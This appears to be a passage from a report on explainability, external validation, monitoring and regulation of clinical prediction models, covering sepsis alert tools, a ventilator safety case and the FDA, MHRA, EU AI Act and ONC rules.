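| Situation | Decision points | Dangerous decision | Share of doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | 29,089 | Little or no fluid, no vasopressors | 54% |
| High blood pressure | 118,869 | Maximum vasopressors | 2.5% |
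| Low blood pressure and probable lack of fluid | 661 | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and too much fluid already | 9,409 | Maximum fluid | 37% |

High blood pressure was four times as common as very low blood pressure. But doctors left very low pressure largely untreated at 1.6% of all decision points and gave maximum vasopressors for high pressure at 0.3%, so the hazard of undertreatment was about five times as common. These figures depend on the patients and on what staff do, so even a perfect explanation of the AI Clinician couldn't have provided them.

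SHAP did help the researchers question their definitions of a dangerous decision. They trained models to predict when doctors would make each one, then used SHAP to explain the predictions. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the 54% were reasonable decisions. Checking this would require reviewing the cases and the patients' outcomes.

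### Adding controls

The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for the four decisions. Doctors had made them 21,489 times in the records. The original program would have recommended them 20,079 times, and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors. Retraining reduced these recommendations but left most of them in place.

A penalty only makes the program less likely to recommend a decision. A separate check could block the maximum dose of vasopressors whenever the recorded blood pressure is above a set limit. This would guarantee that the program never recommends that dose then, and a reviewer could verify the check without understanding the model. The check would need an override, because some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high blood pressure.

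Gigiu also treats explainability as a safety control. The experiments on clinicians suggest it is a weak one, and it can't help when the software raises no alert. For missed sepsis, a better control is for nurses to keep screening patients who have no alert.

### A safety case for a ventilator model

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) show in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* what explanations can add to a safety case. Their neural network predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, so they chose the network and used post-hoc explanations to support two claims about it.

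One claim is that the network relies on medically valid factors. An attribution method ranked the patient's sedation level first, the share of oxygen in the supplied air second and the ventilator mode third, which fits a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. This is some evidence that the network hasn't learned nonsense. But staff choose the ventilator mode, and they may change it because they already plan to remove the breathing tube. The network could then be predicting their plan, much as the discharge model could from the words "likely home tomorrow". Testing the network on patients whose settings staff haven't yet changed would help show whether it is doing this.

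The other claim is that small changes in the inputs don't reverse the prediction. For one patient, a program generated three counterfactuals, each changing at least five of the 25 inputs. Jia and colleagues say that one patient isn't enough to establish robustness. Even for this patient, the results don't show that five is the minimum. All three counterfactuals included a successful breathing trial, a new ventilator mode and a lower pressure setting, so two or three changes might be enough to reverse the prediction. A developer could check one set of five changes by running the model on all 30 smaller combinations.

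Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and that a model like theirs will often need clinical trials.

### The Epic sepsis model

External validation tests a model on patients from places or periods that its developers didn't use. The best-known case involves a sepsis model that Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and several later ones found that it ranked patients poorly and that its risk estimates were inaccurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

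Epic's model was a logistic regression, which people can read if it is small and published, but Epic kept it proprietary. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection, so its predictions could partly reflect what doctors already suspected. A reviewer with the list of inputs could have raised this concern before release, but only testing could show how badly the model performed.

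Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read, and trains them on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems:

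| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The gain may come as much from local training and better labels as from the trees, but the result shows that a less readable model can be the safer choice.

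A hospital that copies another hospital's alert threshold risks missing sepsis cases. At Emory's threshold of 37, the Michigan model would catch fewer than 60% of cases. An explanation of how a single alert's score arose wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't show how many patients with sepsis score below the threshold.

The last row also matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. They did so because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available, which means staff need another way to screen these patients. Counting them as missed would lower the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model catches from 60% to about 42%.

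*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar pattern in Epic's other prediction tools, which had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in the company's own. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of the sepsis model.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 300 patients and finds no dangerous failures. The same formula as for XAudit's random pairs gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with no failures in n patients:

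(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Patients without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 30 of the 300 patients belong to a minority group, the test supports an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate for that group. A model that fails for 9.5% of the group and for nobody else has an overall failure rate of 0.95%, which is still within the overall limit. To lower the group's limit to 1%, the hospital has to test the model on 300 patients from that group.

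Real subgroups can be this small. MetroHealth's data covered 103,818 visits, but only 30 of the sepsis cases were in Asian patients. If the model caught 18 of those 30, matching its overall sensitivity of 60%, its true sensitivity for Asian patients could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. Wong and colleagues found no major differences between groups beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates, but they compared AUROCs and typical scores rather than sensitivity.

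The formula is also valid only if the 300 patients are a random sample of those the model will later be used on. For example, the model might fail for 20% of patients with a certain blood cancer and 0.1% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have the cancer, the overall failure rate is 0.3%, and a test on 300 patients has a 41% chance of finding no failures. If the hospital then opens a cancer unit and these patients become 20% of the total, the same model's failure rate rises to about 4%, four times the limit from the test.

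A change in treatment can also make a model's test results out of date. If a model gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk, and a hospital stops sending them straight to intensive care, the old results no longer apply to them. An explanation does help here, because a reviewer who knows that the model links asthma to lower risk can see in advance which change would be dangerous.

### Prospective trials

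External validation shows how well a model predicts, but patients benefit only if staff respond helpfully to the predictions. Testing whether patients benefit usually takes a prospective trial, ideally one that randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model. Wong and colleagues collected their data prospectively, after the sepsis model went live, but they didn't design the study to measure the model's effect on deaths.

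Such trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an alert lowers the death rate among patients with sepsis from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group. It needs more if it randomizes whole wards. The four health systems together recorded 7,401 cases. A smaller trial could measure whether patients get antibiotics sooner, but that wouldn't show that more of them survive.

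An explanation can't substitute for any of this. But if a trial finds no benefit, an explanation may help researchers find out whether the model mostly flagged patients whom doctors were already treating.

### Monitoring after release

Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or clinical practice that makes a model less accurate. Hospitals can watch for it in the inputs, the number of alerts and the outcomes. The ECSF adds the model's explanations to this list, so that a shift in which inputs most affect the model's output can prompt a review.

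The one advantage of checking SHAP values is speed, because a hospital can recalculate them the same day, while outcomes take time to collect. If the sepsis model's sensitivity at MetroHealth fell from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 150 sepsis cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which would take roughly a month. For Asian patients alone, it would take more than five years.

A shift in a model's explanations may be harmless, since retraining can reorder correlated inputs without affecting accuracy. The explanations can also stay the same while patients change in ways the inputs don't record. Gigiu recommends reporting how stable the explanations are and keeping each one with the version of the model it describes. Both recommendations are sensible, and a hospital that finds a shift should then check the error rates.

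Alerts can distort the outcome data. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 labels, which depend partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which can make a false alarm look correct. The researchers think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change when the new version replaced the old one. That suggests the switch itself added little distortion, but the old version may already have influenced what staff ordered.

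### Whether to require explanations

Researchers disagree about whether clinical models should be required to provide explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explanations and consider rigorous validation a more direct way to achieve the same goals.

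Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that post-hoc explanations give users a false impression of understanding, and that regulators should put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

Validation measures accuracy and error rates more directly than explanations do, as critics rightly say, but it can miss a fault that the test records share, as it did with asthma. A trial might have exposed that fault, but only after patients had come to harm. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, which is a good argument for explanations during development. Developers could also discard a sound model this way, because a finding that looks wrong may be a discovery,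 as the link between high platelet counts and sepsis might be.

Babic and colleagues also warn that requiring explanations could rule out the most accurate models, because simple explanations approximate them badly. Whether this happens depends on how a regulator writes the rule. SHAP or LIME will produce numbers for any model, so a rule that only requires an explanation would exclude nothing and guarantee very little. If the rule also set a minimum standard for how faithful the explanation must be to the model, it could exclude accurate models, especially for images.

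*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. It cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw heatmaps as well as the AI's output. Other experiments found no benefit or some harm, so a developer should test each explanation with the people who will use it.

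They also point out, correctly, that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, yet medicine relies on them. But a hospital doesn't accept a surgeon's account of an operation as proof that the surgeon is safe without also looking at the results. By the same standard, a model's explanation is a reason to investigate the model further.

Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations can help doctors predict how an output would change with different inputs. Babic and colleagues have a similar aim, but they would let users change the inputs and rerun the model. Rerunning it shows exactly how the output changes for the case at hand, so it seems the better method where the software allows it.

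The positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Hatherley and colleagues call for detailed monitoring after release, and Cinà and colleagues write that explanations can't replace rigorous evaluation. Cinà and colleagues also doubt that the field is mature enough for hard requirements. They would let developers choose a technique and ask them to justify it. Babic and colleagues prefer readable models for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if those models are somewhat less accurate, because people should know in advance how such decisions are made.

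### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and Babic and colleagues argue that doctors could trust an opaque model in the same way if trials and expert scrutiny support it. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because complex tools can fail in ways that users need to control. Their example is a better argument for training staff in a model's known weaknesses than for explaining single outputs, because radiographers learn how the machine can fail.

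The drug comparison has a bigger weakness. Evidence from trials justifies using a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but Babic and colleagues themselves noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through a pathway that doesn't usually require trials. The comparison therefore supports only opaque models that have passed comparable tests.

Drugs are also more uniform than AI models. A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on what staff measure and how they record it. With Epic's second sepsis model, the model itself also varies, because each health system trains its own version. The difference is one of degree, since drugs can work differently in different patients, but a trial at one hospital is still weaker evidence about the next hospital for a model than for a drug. An unknown mechanism is acceptable for either if the evidence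 is strong enough, which for AI requires more local testing and monitoring.

### Loss of control

Cinà and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that validation alone can't prevent a loss of human control. AI can spread through a health system very quickly. If clinicians can't tell why it recommends something, they may merely carry out its instructions, even if those instructions are usually good. Explanations would let clinicians engage with the machine and disagree with it.

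The danger is plausible, and accuracy figures don't address it. But an explanation gives clinicians more control only if it is faithful and they can spot a fault in it. A merely convincing explanation could reduce their control by making them believe they were supervising the model when they weren't. The argument therefore supports research into better explanations, which Cinà and colleagues mainly call for, more than it supports requiring the current ones.

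Control also depends on whether staff can manage without the software. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, with no alerts to influence the staff, but they couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

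## What regulators ask explanations to do

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

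### The four criteria

To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
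4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under Criterion 1, no model that reads X-rays or mammograms can be exempt from device regulation, however well its developer explains it. A single potassium result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, and software that analyzes patterns is not exempt either. FDA's list of devices also includes any software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn staff of deterioration, which is close to what eCARTv5 does.

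Under criterion 3, software can offer a ranked list of treatments but not a definitive diagnosis. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it, provided the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The tool would be a device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance.

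### The basis for a recommendation

To meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers provide the following information in plain language. The right-hand column shows what each item is about.

| Information | Subject |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | The product |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and their necessary quality | The inputs |
| General method, such as an expert panel, statistics or machine learning | The model, in outline |
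| Data behind the method, including patient groups and collection sites | The development data |
| Results of validation studies, including groups with untested or highly variable performance | Performance |
| Relevant facts and unknowns about the patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs | The patient's record |

Most of this is evidence about data and performance. The summary of the method may include the model's logic but doesn't have to. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the patient. It also faults one example product for not showing which variables had the most influence.

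Information about what the software doesn't know may be the most useful item at the bedside. If software suggests a drug without a recent kidney test result, the doctor can act on a note that the test is missing, and the note is correct whether or not anyone understands the model. Validation results are less useful for a single patient, because a doctor who knows that a tool is wrong for one patient in ten still can't tell whether it is wrong for this one.

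Doctors can check some software's recommendations against a published source. In one FDA example, the software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline, which the doctor can consult. With an opaque model, the doctor has no such guideline to check. The developer could use a method such as SHAP to list influential variables, but the FDA doesn't ask anyone to test whether the list accurately reflects how the model works.

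It's also unclear what would count as the basis for a language model's recommendation. The FDA mentions AI only as one possible method, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidance does not address AI. A model's written reasons could easily be mistaken for a reviewable basis, even though the experiments with hints showed that they often leave out what decided the answer.

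### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Software for urgent decisions can't meet criterion 4, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if its developer publishes everything about it. The FDA previously put this limit under criterion 3. Covington points out that moving it changed little in practice and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

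The examples show only roughly which software counts as time-critical. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings is time-critical. Software that sends patients with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to conservative care is not time-critical, but it would be if the pain came from a recent injury.

The FDA bases the limit on automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that the bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. That is a good reason to exclude urgent uses, but a weaker reason to think that clinicians with more time will review the advice well. The physicians who used CORA had guideline passages in front of them and still followed some of its wrong answers. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians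 reject wrong advice.

### How documentation can change a product's status

In one FDA example, a tool reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and described its purpose, users and outputs in the labeling. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons. The developer didn't adequately disclose the inputs. Clinicians can't see details such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density, or whether the validation data were independent of the training data. They also can't see which variables influenced the recommendations.

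If the developer supplied all of this, the tool could become exempt without any change to its algorithm or error rate. The developer would have to describe the validation results, but the guidance sets no minimum for how good they must be. Information meant to help a clinician review the software would then replace the government's review. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, says in its summary, *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), that the guidance lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

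The exemption is reasonable for software that looks up drug interactions or matches patients to a guideline, since a doctor could do the same work by hand and can check the result. It is much harder to justify for a model that learned its rule from data, because reading about how the model was developed isn't the same as checking its answer. The health secretary can bring exempt software back under the device rules if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but this requires a formal order and a period for public comment.

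### The British workshop and standard

The MHRA was more openly doubtful about explanation methods in its report on the March 2025 workshop. The report isn't formal policy, but it lists three problems from the agency's earlier work. First, explanation methods often add another layer to interpret instead of opening the black box, which can make decisions more convoluted and human error more likely. Second, many explanations lack clarity or detail. Third, people wrongly assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The agency's third point is mostly right for tables of clinical data but much less so for images.

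The workshop also discussed BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard on applying the usual risk-management process for medical devices to machine learning. The standard defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include a weight for each input. For example, a model that uses body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure should show how much weight it gives each one.

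In a points score, those weights are part of the calculation. For an opaque model, the manufacturer has to choose an attribution method, and different methods can give different weights. The standard allows models that nobody can fully explain, but the manufacturer should justify the opacity and add other protections. This part of the standard seems sounder because it relies on controls that a hospital can test.

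Participants tried out three kinds of explanation on OncoFlow, the tool that extracts facts from cancer patients' records and matches them to treatments:

- A written statement summarizes how the system works. Participants found that such statements often say too little about how people will use them, and some wanted a standard template from the MHRA.
- A flowchart shows the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation. Participants wanted it to show which sources were missing, much as the FDA wants software to show unknowns. They also worried that a record leaves out things a clinician would know about the patient, such as family circumstances and preferences.
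- A SHAP chart shows how the wording of a clinical report affects the facts that the AI extracts from it.

The SHAP chart at least covers the extraction stage. But MHRA goes too far in suggesting that such methods can give regulators confidence that decisions rest on real data rather than guesses. A model that relies on a shortcut also uses real data, and a SHAP chart doesn't show how often OncoFlow extracts the wrong fact.

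Some participants questioned whether human oversight would work. Clinicians may start to doubt themselves when they override a machine, and nobody could say how clinicians would detect an error in the machine's logic in practice. If a second AI checks the first and the two disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and both could be wrong. The MHRA expected the Airlock's findings to inform the National AI Commission, which is meant to help create a British framework for regulating AI in healthcare.

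### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. EU device rules usually require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The device rules have no equivalent of the American exemption, so a developer can't avoid them by making the software easier to review.

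Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that an opaque model complies if it comes with good performance data and clear instructions.

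Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. A developer could meet these requirements with training and a well-designed screen. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI.

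Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A program that reads mammograms isn't covered merely because it is a medical device.

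Where the right applies, the patient is entitled to learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could answer, "The software put you in the lower-priority group, and the nurse agreed because your pulse and blood pressure were normal." This would help a patient challenge the decision, for instance if the recorded blood pressure was someone else's. The hospital would not have to explain the model's internal calculation.

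Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 text set the date at August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

### The American rule on health records

Another American rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, whether or not they are medical devices. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for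 monitoring.

AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that ONC meant the attributes to help organizations judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. The comparison fits because the attributes list what went into a model and how well it did in tests, but include little about how it reaches an output.

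Hospitals will lose this source of evidence when HTI-5, a rule ONC finalized in October 2026, removes the attributes. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement applies until then. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept the plan to remove the attributes. Developers of certified software will also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

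Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC wanted to remove the labels because clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

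The FDA exempts software partly because clinicians can read about its data and validation. ONC, which is in the same department, is dropping a similar disclosure partly because clinicians don't read it. ONC is probably right about that, which undermines the FDA's reason for the exemption. ONC also can't rely on the FDA to review software the FDA exempts.

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic suggests that they write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record how often staff override the software. Its example of what such records can show is a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. Some of those may have been doubtful cases that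 the AI was right to leave to a person, but a list of attributes wouldn't have revealed the 22-in-38 figure.

### Which of the five claims each regime covers

This table compares what the three sets of rules ask developers to provide for each of the five claims about a clinical model:

| Claim | FDA exemption | ONC attributes, until December 28 | EU AI Act, once it applies to devices |
|---|---|---|---|
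| The explanation matches the model | A reviewable basis, but no test of the match | Nothing | Features that help explain the output, where applicable, but no test of the match |
| The labels match the patients' real condition | A description of the data | A description of the data | An examination of what the data are supposed to measure |
| The model works on new patients | Validation results | Validation results | Stated and tested accuracy |
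| It works comparably well across groups | Known gaps in performance | Fairness measures | Performance by group, when appropriate |
| People make fewer harmful errors | Usability tests in some cases | References to any outcome studies | Tools for oversight |

None of the three requires a developer to show that an explanation is faithful, although two rely on people to use explanations or similar information to oversee the software. BS/AAMI 34971 comes closer because its definition refers to the factors that actually influence a decision. However, a manufacturer could still meet that definition with weights from an untested method.

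The entry on labels under the EU AI Act comes from Article 10, which requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. The developer of a sepsis model would have to consider whether Sepsis-3 labels identify the patients who have sepsis, which they often didn't in the German intensive care unit. A stated assumption may still be wrong, but it gives an assessor a reason to ask for a comparison of the labels with doctors' diagnoses.

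The FDA column covers only exempt software. Developers of regulated devices usually have to satisfy the agency before sale, but they can often do so without a clinical trial. A device can therefore pass FDA review without evidence that clinicians who use it make fewer harmful errors.
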